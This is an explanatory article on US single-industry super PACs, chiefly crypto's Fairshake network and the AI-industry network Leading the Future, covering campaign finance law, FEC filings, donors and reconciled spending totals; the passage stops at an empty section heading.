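# Leading the Future and the crypto super PACs: what industry money does in US elections

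## What is a single-industry super PAC?

A super PAC (political action committee) is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not contribute to candidates or coordinate with them. Most large super PACs support a party or a single candidate. A single-industry super PAC raises its money from one industry and spends it to elect lawmakers who favour that industry's regulatory aims, regardless of party.

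The cryptocurrency industry built the best-known example, Fairshake, and many observers credited it with deciding races in 2024. A year later, a group of AI investors and executives set up Leading the Future on the same model. Its main funders are the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president and his wife. It backs candidates who want light, national rules for AI, and its main aim is federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. Fairshake and Leading the Future are each a network made up of a lead super PAC and the affiliated committees and nonprofit that it funds or works with.

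Rules that predate both industries' interest in elections govern what such a network can do and how much outsiders can learn about it.

### The two rulings of 2010

Until 2010, federal law barred corporations and unions from spending their own treasury money on ads that urged a vote for or against a candidate, or on broadcast ads that merely named a candidate in the last weeks before an election. Both bans ended with a lawsuit by Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation that had made a documentary against Hillary Clinton. It wanted to pay cable companies to offer the film free, on demand, within 30 days of the 2008 primaries. It sued because it feared civil and criminal penalties, according to a case summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

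On January 21, 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the whole ban by five votes to four, though it could have ruled on the film alone. Its reasoning on corruption mattered most for what came next. The Court reasoned that a contribution to a candidate can be part of a bargain, but that an independent expenditure cannot, because it is made without the candidate's cooperation. An independent expenditure is spending that openly urges a vote for or against a candidate without such cooperation. The distinction goes back to *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which argued that an ad is worth less to a candidate when it isn't arranged in advance, and so is less likely to be traded for favours. The Court left the ban on corporate contributions to candidates in place and upheld the disclosure rules.

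Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the $5,000 annual limit on what each person could give to SpeechNow.org, a group of people who wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can giving money to a group that does nothing else. The group still had to register and report, according to the FEC's summary of the case. The FEC then confirmed that such committees, now called super PACs, could also take corporate and union money.

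A lower court had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in the same case. It found that the nominally independent groups of the 2004 election were "uniquely positioned to serve as conduits for corruption", and it worried that wealthy donors would hide behind misleading names. The worry about names has held up well, since viewers can't tell from "Fairshake" or "Leading the Future" which industry paid for the ad.

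### What it may do, and what a company PAC or a nonprofit may do

Companies had PACs long before 2010, but these were much weaker than super PACs. The law calls a company's ordinary PAC a separate segregated fund. The FEC's *Understanding the SSF and its connected organization* explains that the company may control the fund and pay its running costs, but the money for candidates has to come from individuals. The company may ask only its shareholders, its executives and administrators, and their families. Each person may give up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC may give up to $5,000 per candidate per election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). A company PAC therefore needs at least 200 donors to collect $1 million in a year, while a super PAC can take the same sum from the company's treasury in one payment.

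| | Company's ordinary PAC | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of money | Shareholders, managers, their families | Individuals, companies, unions, other committees | Individuals, companies, other groups |
| Limit per donor | $5,000 a year | None | None |
| Gifts to federal candidates | Up to $5,000 per election | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Ads urging a vote | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if politics is not its primary activity |
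| Public donor names | Yes, above $200 | Yes, above $200 | Mostly no |

Some donors may not give to a super PAC at all. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations. The bar on contractors matters for technology firms that sell to the government, though their executives may still give their own money. (The hybrid PACs of that title keep two bank accounts, one for limited gifts that can go to candidates and one for unlimited money that can only buy independent expenditures.)

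A super PAC may not coordinate its ads with a candidate. An ad made in consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request or suggestion, counts as an in-kind contribution, which a super PAC may not make. Candidates may help a super PAC raise money, but they may ask each donor for no more than $5,000 a year. Close to an election, broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rate, while a super PAC pays the market price, so its dollar buys less television than a candidate's.

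Political parties now have more freedom than super PACs to coordinate spending with candidates. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, as reported in CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026). Some observers think this will help parties compete with super PACs. But the ruling came late in the election cycle, and its larger effects may come in 2028 and after, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures*.

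The third vehicle is the nonprofit arm, called a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code. Its purpose is to promote social welfare. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets it do some political work as long as that is not its primary activity, but there is no settled way to measure this. Its attraction is privacy. It files a yearly tax return, but the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that the public version need not identify donors. PBS reported that later Treasury guidance allowed these groups to withhold donors' names from the IRS as well.

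A nonprofit that makes independent expenditures must report them to the FEC. For years, the FEC required it to name only donors who gave to further the specific expenditure being reported. Few donors earmark gifts that narrowly, so the reports often listed ads but no donors. A court threw out that rule in *CREW v. FEC*, but the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* points out that a nonprofit can still give to a super PAC and let it buy the ads. The super PAC's report then names the nonprofit as the donor. Democrats in Congress have tried since 2010 to close this gap with the DISCLOSE Act. It passed the House that year, 219 to 206, but failed in the Senate, and no later version has become law.

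### How to read a filing

A super PAC's regular report to the FEC is a set of accounts. Receipts are the money that has come in, with the name of everyone who gave more than $200. Disbursements are everything that has gone out: independent expenditures, but also salaries, consultants, polling and transfers to other committees. Cash on hand is what remains, and the figures have to satisfy

$$\text{cash at end} = \text{cash at start} + \text{receipts} - \text{disbursements}.$$

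Transfers are where outsiders go wrong. Suppose that a company gives $10 million to a lead super PAC. The lead committee spends $3 million on ads and transfers $4 million to an affiliate, which spends $3.5 million on ads of its own. (The numbers are invented.)

| $ million | Lead committee | Affiliate | Sum of the two reports | True network total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipts | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
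| Disbursements | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Independent expenditures | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cash on hand | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The two committees' receipts add up to $14 million, although only $10 million came into the network. Both reports are correct, but the $4 million transfer is a receipt for the affiliate and a disbursement for the lead committee, so it inflates the combined totals for both categories. Independent expenditures can be added without double counting, as can cash on hand if the figures are for the same date. Such transfers are routine because a super PAC may take unlimited sums from other committees.

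A second way to count the same money twice is to add a committee's quick notices of independent expenditures to its regular reports. A committee must file these notices within 48 hours once its spending reaches $10,000 for a given race, and within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000 in the last 20 days before the vote. The committee then lists the same spending again in its next regular report, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, so a total should use one or the other.

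The regular reports are slower. In an election year, a quarterly filer reports in April, July and October, and again after the general election, which in 2026 meant December 3. In a year without federal elections, it files only two reports. The FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)* lists the due dates as July 31 for accounts to the end of June and January 31, 2026 for accounts to the end of December. This is why so much news about political money arrives at the end of January. Leading the Future started in the second half of 2025, so its year-end report was also its first public list of donors.

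Voters can find out within a day or two that a committee is attacking a candidate. But if the money came in during the last weeks before an election, the delay means they learn who gave it only after they have voted.

A super PAC's FEC reports can leave out several things. They list money only once it arrives, so a network that announces $100 million may have received much less. They name whoever wrote the cheque, which may be a nonprofit or a shell company, so the original source can be missing. Spending on state races generally falls under state law. Issue ads by the network's nonprofit arm, such as one that praises a bill and gives a senator's phone number, usually stay out of FEC reports unless they are broadcast ads that name a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election.

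The FEC also could not act on a false report during the 2026 campaign, because it needs four members to approve enforcement and had lost its quorum in the spring of 2025. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on December 7 that only two commissioners remained, with a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, and that the Senate was about to vote on two more commissioners. Staff continued to publish reports and flag missing data. The totals are probably still accurate, because a large committee has professional treasurers and little to gain from misstating them. Coordination is more likely to be a problem, since no set of accounts would reveal it.

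### Why primaries attract this money

Most seats in the House of Representatives are safe, meaning the district leans so strongly toward one party that there is little doubt who will win in November, even before any campaign spending. The voters in that party's primary effectively choose the representative. In recent midterm years, only about one in five eligible voters voted in either party's primary.

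In a hypothetical district where 250,000 people vote in November and the dominant party wins by 30 points, more than 37,500 voters would have to switch sides to change the result. If 50,000 people vote in that party's primary and the top two candidates finish 4,000 votes apart, a little over 2,000 voters switching between them would be enough. A million dollars comes to $4 per November voter and $20 per primary voter.

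In theory, primary voters are also easier to sway with ads. In November, most people vote for their party regardless of the ads they have seen. In a primary, every candidate has the same party label, and when no incumbent is running, many voters have barely heard of any of them. This doesn't prove that the money works. A committee that usually backs favourites will back many winners even if its spending has no effect on the results.

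### Industry committees before crypto

Industries had spent on elections for decades, mostly through ordinary PACs and mostly on incumbents. The National Association of Realtors, the trade body for estate agents, has long had one of the largest PACs in the country, which gives to both parties. After 2010 the association added a super PAC, the National Association of Realtors Congressional Fund, which has paid for ads and mailings for friendly candidates in both parties. This spending helps the association maintain good relations with politicians but does little to intimidate them.

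As early as 1986, the American Medical Association's PAC tried to unseat Pete Stark and Andrew Jacobs, two House Democrats who had supported limits on Medicare fees. It spent several hundred thousand dollars, a large sum at the time, on independent expenditures against them, but both kept their seats.

The closest model for what crypto did came from outside industry. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, launched a single-issue super PAC called the United Democracy Project for the 2022 elections. It concentrates on primaries, mainly Democratic ones, though it has also spent against Republicans. Its ads often leave Israel out and focus on whatever will hurt or help the candidate locally. In 2024 it spent more than $14 million against Jamaal Bowman, a Democratic congressman from New York, and about $8 million against Cori Bush of Missouri. Both lost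 their primaries, though people still argue about how much the money mattered, since both were already vulnerable.

Hardly any part of the crypto method was new. The realtors had worked with both parties, the doctors had targeted particular lawmakers over a regulatory dispute, and AIPAC had shown how to put very large sums into primaries. The crypto companies combined these approaches, using money straight from corporate treasuries, over the single regulatory question of which rules should govern digital assets and which agency should apply them. An industry with a single question has good reason to seek support from both parties, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and one party rarely has that many. Which party controls Congress matters little to such an industry, as long as enough members on each side would rather have its money behind them than against them. Lawmakers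 risk the least by going along when few voters care about the question.

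## How did crypto companies build Fairshake?

Crypto money first reached congressional elections on a large scale in 2022, and much of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, then one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. He was the main funder of Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent about $24 million in that year's Democratic primaries. Its platform was pandemic prevention, and it said it wanted lawmakers who would plan for the long term.

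ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac* lists the committee's total spending for the cycle as $28.2 million, less than half a million of it after August. The committee spent at least $1 million supporting Shontel Brown of Ohio and at least $2 million supporting Lucy McBath of Georgia, who were both already in Congress and both won. It spent the most, at least $7 million, on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in a new Oregon district. Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who won about twice as many votes. A rival had accused Flynn's campaign of illegally coordinating with the committee, which the committee denied.

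Protect Our Future was a forerunner of Fairshake in its funding and its focus on primaries, but not in its stated aim. GMI PAC, named after the crypto slogan "Gonna Make It", was closer to Fairshake. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned to spend $20 million on candidates who favoured the industry. It had raised a little over $11 million by the end of September 2022, according to The Block's *FTX-funded PACs plan flurry of ads in lead-up to midterm elections* (2022). Its donors included Bankman-Fried and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz.

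GMI PAC passed money to two other super PACs, Web3 Forward and Crypto Innovation, which bought the ads. Web3 Forward spent more than $1 million in early 2022 to help Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat who later won her seat. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Crypto Innovation in the 2022 cycle* shows transfers from GMI PAC of between $50,000 and $500,000 each, which were small by later standards.

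CoinDesk (2022) reported a week after the vote that all 19 candidates GMI PAC backed in the general election had won, and that 16 of them were new to Congress. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because it leaves out any candidates who had already lost a primary, and winning every race suggests that the committee mostly picked likely winners.

By then the committee also had to defend its ties to Bankman-Fried. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, three days after the election, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for an $8 billion fraud. According to *Cryptobros United* (Claypool, 2024), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, he had openly given more than $40 million, mainly to help Democrats, and claimed to have given Republicans about as much through groups that need not name their donors. Prosecutors alleged that some of his giving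 was illegal but later dropped the campaign finance charge.

The collapse left the industry with few public defenders in Washington and a poor reputation outside it. In a 2023 Pew survey, 75% of Americans who had heard of cryptocurrency lacked confidence in its safety and reliability. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, in June 2023. The SEC was already suing the payments company Ripple, and by early 2024 it was seeking nearly $2 billion in penalties in that case. Both companies had a lot to gain from a Congress that would write new rules and take away some of the SEC's power.

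### Three committees

Fairshake registered with the FEC on March 23, 2023, a little over four months after the FTX bankruptcy. Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, registered six days later, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats, registered on August 18. An FEC registration lists a treasurer but not founders, so it is hard to say who first had the idea. Donor lists show that the money came from Coinbase, Ripple and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in both companies. The network's spokesman is Josh Vlasto, who had worked for two leading New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo.

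Fairshake collects nearly all the money for itself and its two affiliates, Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress. For 2024, outside donors gave the three committees about $172 million, of which only $9.6 million went directly to the affiliates. Fairshake then sent $54.6 million to Defend American Jobs and $31.7 million to Protect Progress, according to the pages *Defend American Jobs* and *Protect Progress* on Follow the Crypto, a tracking site run by the researcher Molly White.

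Between February and July 2024, Fairshake mostly sent its two affiliates matching amounts. Each got $5 million on February 16, $4.9 million on June 3 and $4.5 million on July 15. Defend American Jobs also got an extra $5 million in May. On August 8, Fairshake sent Defend American Jobs $20 million, and five days later that committee began a large advertising campaign in the Ohio Senate race. Fairshake sent it another $15 million in September. Protect Progress got a total of $15 million in August and September.

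The network kept most of its money in its lead committee, Fairshake, until it had chosen a race. Because it hadn't divided the money between the parties at the start, it could use the whole reserve against any candidate in either party. Having separate committees also lets the network enter Republican and Democratic primaries under different names. Someone who looks up the donors to Defend American Jobs will mostly find Fairshake, and has to check Fairshake's own filing to find Coinbase.

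Fairshake buys ads too. It spent $40.7 million on its own independent expenditures in the 2024 cycle, on candidates of both parties.

### The donors

Nearly 90% of Fairshake's money for the 2024 elections arrived in two months, December 2023 and May 2024. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake* lists gifts totalling about $58 million for December, when the network introduced itself publicly and announced that its three committees had raised $78 million. In late May, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase each announced another $25 million within a week, and the trading firm Jump Crypto gave $10 million.

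Over the cycle, Coinbase gave the three committees $48.5 million from its own treasury and Ripple gave $48 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $47 million between them. Their firm announced these gifts as its own, but the filings list the two men as the donors. Jump Crypto gave $15 million, and Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, founders of the exchange Gemini, gave $5 million. Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong, the exchange Kraken, the stablecoin company Circle and the investor Fred Wilson each gave about $1 million.

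Fairshake relied on a few large donors rather than a broad movement of crypto owners. DL News' *Why crypto's Fairshake super PAC has raised 20% less money than people think* found that, by the end of June 2024, three companies and their founders or employees had supplied almost 84% of the money, and only 58 donors had given more than $200.

The donors were open about what they wanted. Horowitz announced in late 2023 that his firm would enter electoral politics for the first time, as "non-partisan, one issue voters" on technology. Armstrong said the industry needed more political power to stop the SEC from being used against it. "Money moves the needle," he told Axios. Claypool counted eight companies among the network's donors by May 2024, and four of them had settled SEC charges or were still fighting them. For Ripple, $48 million was small next to the penalty it faced, although nobody could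 have known whether the spending would help.

### Why the published totals differ

Press reports and trackers put the network's 2024 money at about $130 million to more than $200 million. The totals differ mostly because the sources count different things, but also because some count the same dollars twice.

The lower figures are for spending. The three committees made $133.0 million in independent expenditures in 2023 and 2024, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025). White rounds this to $130 million. *Fairshake*, a profile published after the election, gives $139 million, which probably includes overhead such as salaries and polling.

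The higher figures are for receipts, which can count gifts of cryptocurrency twice. A committee reports a crypto gift at its value that day, then reports the proceeds when it sells the crypto, and the FEC's online totals add the two together. The same gift also inflates disbursements, so cash on hand is still correct. With this double counting, Fairshake appeared to have raised $203 million by June 2024, a figure that OpenSecrets, which compiles campaign finance data, took directly from the FEC. DL News removed the double entries, along with refunds from advertising firms, and was left with about $162 million.

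Double-counting of Coinbase's gifts probably explains nearly all of the gap of about $41 million. Its two largest gifts, of $15.5 million and $25 million, add up to $40.5 million. Counting them twice would also explain why *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (Moore, 2024) put Coinbase's contributions at around $86 million when its itemised gifts to Fairshake come to $45.5 million. Smaller donors show the same pattern. Claypool lists $1,995,942 from Phil Potter, a former executive at the crypto companies Tether and Bitfinex, which is, to the nearest dollar, twice the gift of $997,971.14 in Follow the Crypto's list.

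Transfers are the other source of error. In *Follow the Crypto*, the article that launched her site, White first put the combined total for crypto committees at $203 million. (It seems to be a coincidence that this matches the inflated figure for Fairshake alone.) She corrected the total to $187 million after finding that she had counted transfers to the affiliates twice. The corrected figure is still about $15 million more than the sum of the outside gifts. Fairshake had sent its affiliates almost exactly that much by the end of May, so some double counting may have remained.

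Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* counts a different set of gifts. Its $119 million total covers only gifts from crypto companies, which leaves out Andreessen and Horowitz, but it includes gifts to committees outside the Fairshake network. Coinbase's $50.5 million, for example, includes $500,000 to each of four super PACs that help the parties in House and Senate races.

| Total | What it counts | Whose money | Period |
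| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $119 million | Gifts from crypto companies, without individuals | Fairshake network and other committees | To August 2024 |
| $133 million | Independent expenditures | All three committees | 2023–24 |
| $139 million | Spending, probably with overheads | All three committees | 2024 elections |
| $162 million | Contributions, without double entries | Fairshake alone | To October 2024 |
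| **$172 million** | **Contributions, without double entries or transfers** | **All three committees** | **To October 2024** |
| $187 million | Receipts, perhaps with some transfers counted twice | Crypto committees combined | To May 2024 |
| $203 million | Gross receipts, with double entries | Fairshake alone | To June 2024 |
| $260 million | Gross receipts, with double entries and gifts meant for 2026 | Fairshake alone | 2023–24 |

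Fairshake raised $172 million for the 2024 elections and spent $133 million on ads and other direct appeals to voters. For most purposes, these are the best figures to use.

The $260 million in the last row is the FEC's own total for Fairshake, but a rough check shows that it is misleading. The same FEC table lists $195.8 million in disbursements. Independent expenditures of $40.7 million and transfers of about $86 million leave $69 million of that unexplained. This is far too much for a committee of this size to spend on salaries and consultants, so most of it must be double entries.

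### A few expensive races and many small ones

Vlasto said the plan was to use the money strategically to "build a sustainable, bipartisan crypto and blockchain coalition". In practice, Fairshake spent very large sums on a few races, often against critics of the industry, and small sums on many candidates friendly to it.

Fairshake's first large target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. It spent $10 million on ads against her before the March 2024 primary, which she lost. According to *Fairshake*, a profile by FactCheck.org, the network reportedly saw her as a future ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's best-known critic of crypto.

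That same month, Vlasto told the New York Times that the network would also enter the Democratic Senate primaries in Maryland and Michigan and the general elections in Ohio and Montana. Ohio's Sherrod Brown and Montana's Jon Tester, both Democrats, sat on the Senate Banking Committee and had criticized crypto harshly. Vlasto said the network had not decided whether to support or oppose them. It seems unlikely that the network would ever have supported them, but leaving the question open had no downside and gave both senators months to think about which side it would take.

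The network spent by far the most in Ohio. By late September, Defend American Jobs had spent $40.1 million on ads for Brown's opponent, Bernie Moreno, almost all of it in one month, according to Moore. That was about 30% of the three committees' spending for the whole cycle.

Compare this with what the network spent on its friends. Claypool's tables for early May 2024 include ten House members of both parties whom the network had supported with between $46,000 and $125,000 each. Together they come to about $930,000, less than a tenth of what Fairshake had spent against Porter alone. (The money paid for ads and other messages in their favour.)

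By October the sums had become almost standard. Defend American Jobs spent $100,000 on ads for each of Andy Barr, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, three Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, which handles crypto bills. Protect Progress did the same for the Democrats Ro Khanna, Ritchie Torres and Suhas Subramanyam. Khanna and Torres had some of the safest seats in the country, so probably no one expected these ads to change the result. They make more sense as a sign of goodwill, and perhaps as a hint of what the network could do for a member at risk of losing.

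Some of the money fits neither description. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Shomari Figures, a newcomer in an Alabama primary, and about $3 million each on two Republicans running for the Senate, Jim Banks of Indiana and Jim Justice of West Virginia. It spent more than $10 million supporting Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat whose Republican opponent also presented himself as pro-crypto. This spending looks like an attempt to gain allies early in their House or Senate careers.

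Fairshake and its affiliates also mostly stayed out of the 2024 Senate race of their most prominent critic, Warren. She was up for re-election against John Deaton, a lawyer popular with crypto owners, and Ripple gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting him. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, thinks the network saw the race as unwinnable and needed to back winners to look powerful. That seems right, and it means the network targeted the critics it thought it could beat, which matters when judging its record.

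### Stand With Crypto and the Cedar Innovation Foundation

Two other organisations did work that the super PACs could not do as well. The first was Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase created in 2023. It presents itself as a movement of crypto owners and grades politicians from A to F on their statements and votes about crypto. According to White, Coinbase was also organising a PAC of the same name in 2024.

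The grades gave the industry a public measure of which politicians were friendly to it. Fairshake is a separate organisation and was not bound by them, but at least one candidate saw the scorecard and the advertising money as parts of the same operation. Mike Rogers, Slotkin's opponent in Michigan, was baffled when the network backed her. According to White, he remarked that $3 million was apparently what it cost to turn an F into an A. Rogers was a losing candidate with a grievance, so his remark is weak evidence that anyone traded grades for favours.

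The second organisation, the Cedar Innovation Foundation, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit incorporated in Delaware in 2023. It does not disclose its donors, leaders or location, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. It has run ads against senators sceptical of crypto and against SEC nominees. A super PAC could pay for such campaigns, but it would have to name its donors.

Cedar denies any formal connection with Fairshake, but Vlasto speaks for both, and White cites a CNBC report that Coinbase is one of Cedar's backers. These links make it reasonable to treat Cedar as the network's nonprofit arm, though they are the only evidence. Outsiders can't tell how much Cedar has spent, so every total for the network is too low by an unknown amount.

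### The reserve for 2026

Fairshake began raising money for 2026 almost as soon as the 2024 election ended. Only part of the $64.2 million it held at the end of 2024 was left over from the campaign, though many accounts describe all of it that way. A report through November 25, 2024 shows $54.3 million in cash and $23.0 million in new receipts, without which the committee would have had about $31 million. This matches the post-election profile, which put the leftover at about $30 million and reported that the main donors had promised another $73 million.

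Fairshake raised about $129 million more in 2025 for the new cycle. By White's count, nearly all of it came from Coinbase ($56 million), Ripple ($48 million) and Andreessen Horowitz ($24 million). The Winklevoss twins and Kraken, who had given to Fairshake in 2024, moved their money to a new super PAC that openly supports President Trump's crypto plans. According to Sludge's *Crypto, AI and AIPAC Set to Smash Super PAC Spending Records* (2026), much of Fairshake's late money came in December, when Congress was debating the network's top priority, a bill to regulate crypto markets called the CLARITY Act.

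At the end of 2025, Fairshake had $191.0 million in cash, Defend American Jobs $0.8 million and Protect Progress $1.1 million, for a total of $193.0 million (FEC, 2026). Follow the Crypto also reports $193 million, but that figure covers Fairshake alone and adds $129.2 million in new contributions to $64.2 million carried over, before subtracting spending. The cash total is the figure that mattered to candidates, and it was $60 million more than the network spent on independent expenditures in the whole 2024 cycle.

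## What did the January 2026 filings show, and how closely does the network copy Fairshake?

Leading the Future filed its first accounts on January 30, in the same round of filings that revealed Fairshake's $193.0 million. The accounts show about $51 million raised and just under $50 million in cash. The network had already told reporters that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington.

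The two sets of numbers are consistent, because the network's own totals also cover groups that don't file such accounts with the FEC, mainly its nonprofit arm, Build American AI. But the gap is large, and a candidate considering defying the network would have wanted to know how much of it was promises rather than money.

### From $125 million to $51 million

Leading the Future's year-end *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers August 15, 2025, when the lead committee registered, through December 31. It lists $50.31 million in receipts, of which $50.1 million was contributions and about $210,000 was bank interest. The committee paid out $11.04 million and had $39.27 million left. It had no debts and had not bought any ads.

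The network has two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each received $5 million from the lead committee in 2025, so nearly all the money they received was already counted in the lead committee's report.

| $ million, to December 31, 2025 | Leading the Future | Think Big | American Mission | Network total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
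| Receipts as reported | 50.31 | 5.50 | 5.25 | 61.06 |
| Less transfers from the lead committee | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| New money | 50.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **51.06** |
| Cash | 39.27 | 5.4 | 5.0 | **49.6** |

Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives almost the same totals, $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash. The small difference in the amount raised is probably the interest.

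So the filings account for 41% of the money the network said it had raised and 71% of the cash it said it held. That leaves about $74 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. In millions of dollars, with $N$ for what outside donors had given to the nonprofit arm and $P$ for promises that donors had not yet paid,

$$51.1 + N + P = 125, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N + P \approx 74.$$

Suppose first that there were no promises and the whole $125 million had arrived. With $70 million left, the network would have spent $55 million by New Year. The three super PACs had spent about $1.5 million, so Build American AI would have had to spend about $54 million in a few months. That is much more than the network's super PACs spent on ads for and against candidates in the whole 2026 cycle. This is very unlikely, so $P$ must have been large.

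In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported. That was about $15 million more than it had announced in January, but the lead committee alone had received a $25 million gift in between. The January total must therefore have included roughly $10 million of that gift before it was paid.

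Two sums of $25 million suggest how the January total was split. In February, Wired reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had pledged another $25 million for 2026, citing a person with direct knowledge (quoted on Ftrain). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the $25 million that arrived in the first quarter. If the January total included both sums as promises, then $P$ was $50 million and $N$ about $24 million. Build American AI would have held the missing $20 million in cash after spending about $4 million, which is plausible for a new advocacy group. No document confirms this, but it fits every published number. It would also explain the $100 million that the network announced at its launch, as the sum of two $50 million gifts.

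Press statements are unregulated, so a network can include promised money in the fundraising totals it announces, but a false entry in an FEC report can bring penalties.

NOTUS also mistakenly reported in January that the lead committee had given $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI. Those payments would total $15 million, but the committee had paid out only $11.04 million. Its itemised list shows $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on December 15, and $500,000 to Build American AI on October 9. The other $539,408 went on running costs such as lawyers, consultants and a poll. The $5 million figure for Build American AI may come from a misplaced decimal point, or the nonprofit may have received more money from another source.

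### Who gave the money

Andreessen and Horowitz donated a week after the lead committee registered and four days before the public heard of it. The Brockmans donated three weeks later.

| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million each | August 22, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | August 22, 2025 | Leading the Future |
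| Greg and Anna Brockman | $12.5 million each | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway, a venture capitalist | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | By December 31, 2025 | American Mission |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million each | February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future |

Lonsdale Enterprises is the company of Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software firm Palantir. He and Conway each gave to only one party's affiliate, which donors with strong party loyalties may prefer to giving to a shared fund.

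The payments from Andreessen and Horowitz came through a company, a16z Capital Management LLC. The reports list the company's payment and then attribute half of it to each man, as they would for a partnership, so adding up all the lines counts the money twice. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group sent to the FEC in May, makes this mistake. It lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz "as well as" $50 million from their firm. With the Brockmans and Perplexity, its list adds up to $125.1 million, when only $75.1 million had reached the lead committee. The complaint also puts the network's funding at over $125 million, but it may have taken that figure from the network's own announcement, in which case the match is a coincidence.

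The total for the full cycle has a different error. *Leading the Future*, a tracking page from Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed, lists $80.8 million raised: $75.1 million by the lead committee, $5.5 million by Think Big and $250,000 by American Mission. But $5 million of Think Big's money was a transfer from the lead committee, so it was counted twice. Outside donors gave $75.85 million, which matches the sum of the page's own donor list.

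The share from the four largest donors is then

$$\frac{50 + 25}{75.85} \approx 98.9\%.$$

The four donors' share would be 93% even with the inflated total. All other donors, inside and outside the AI industry, gave the network's super PACs $850,000. The four donors amount to two sources, one investment firm and one married couple, so the network could have lost a third or more of its income if either had changed their minds.

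The network had named most of its donors in its August 2025 announcement, so the filings were useful mainly for showing how much of the money each one gave. The announcement had presented Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity as supporters alongside the main funders, which made the coalition look broader than its funding was.

### Did the Brockmans pay a second $25 million?

No public report shows that they did. Leading the Future's first-quarter *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists one contribution, the $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz. After interest and $13 million in transfers, the committee had $51.14 million at the end of March.

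The lead committee's cash balance is enough to show that it did not receive a $25 million gift in the second quarter. It sent another $10 million to each of its two affiliates and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Subtracting those transfers from its earlier balance of $51.1 million leaves $31.1 million, and interest and small items could explain the other $0.4 million. With a $25 million gift, the committee would have ended June with well over $50 million.

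The evidence for later months is less direct. Citation Needed's page, which covers spending to the end of the cycle, still lists only the Brockmans' gifts of September 2025 and puts the lead committee's contributions at $75.1 million, the same as on February 11. In October the whole network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. That is roughly the amount expected from receipts of $76 million, and far too little if another $25 million had come in.

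The Brockmans may have given the money to Build American AI, which would not have to name them. They may also have withheld it, or paid it too late for the trackers to include. Whichever it was, the lead committee seems to have relied on money it already had from mid-February to the election. Fairshake's donors, by contrast, gave their network tens of millions of dollars more in May 2024.

### How close is the copy?

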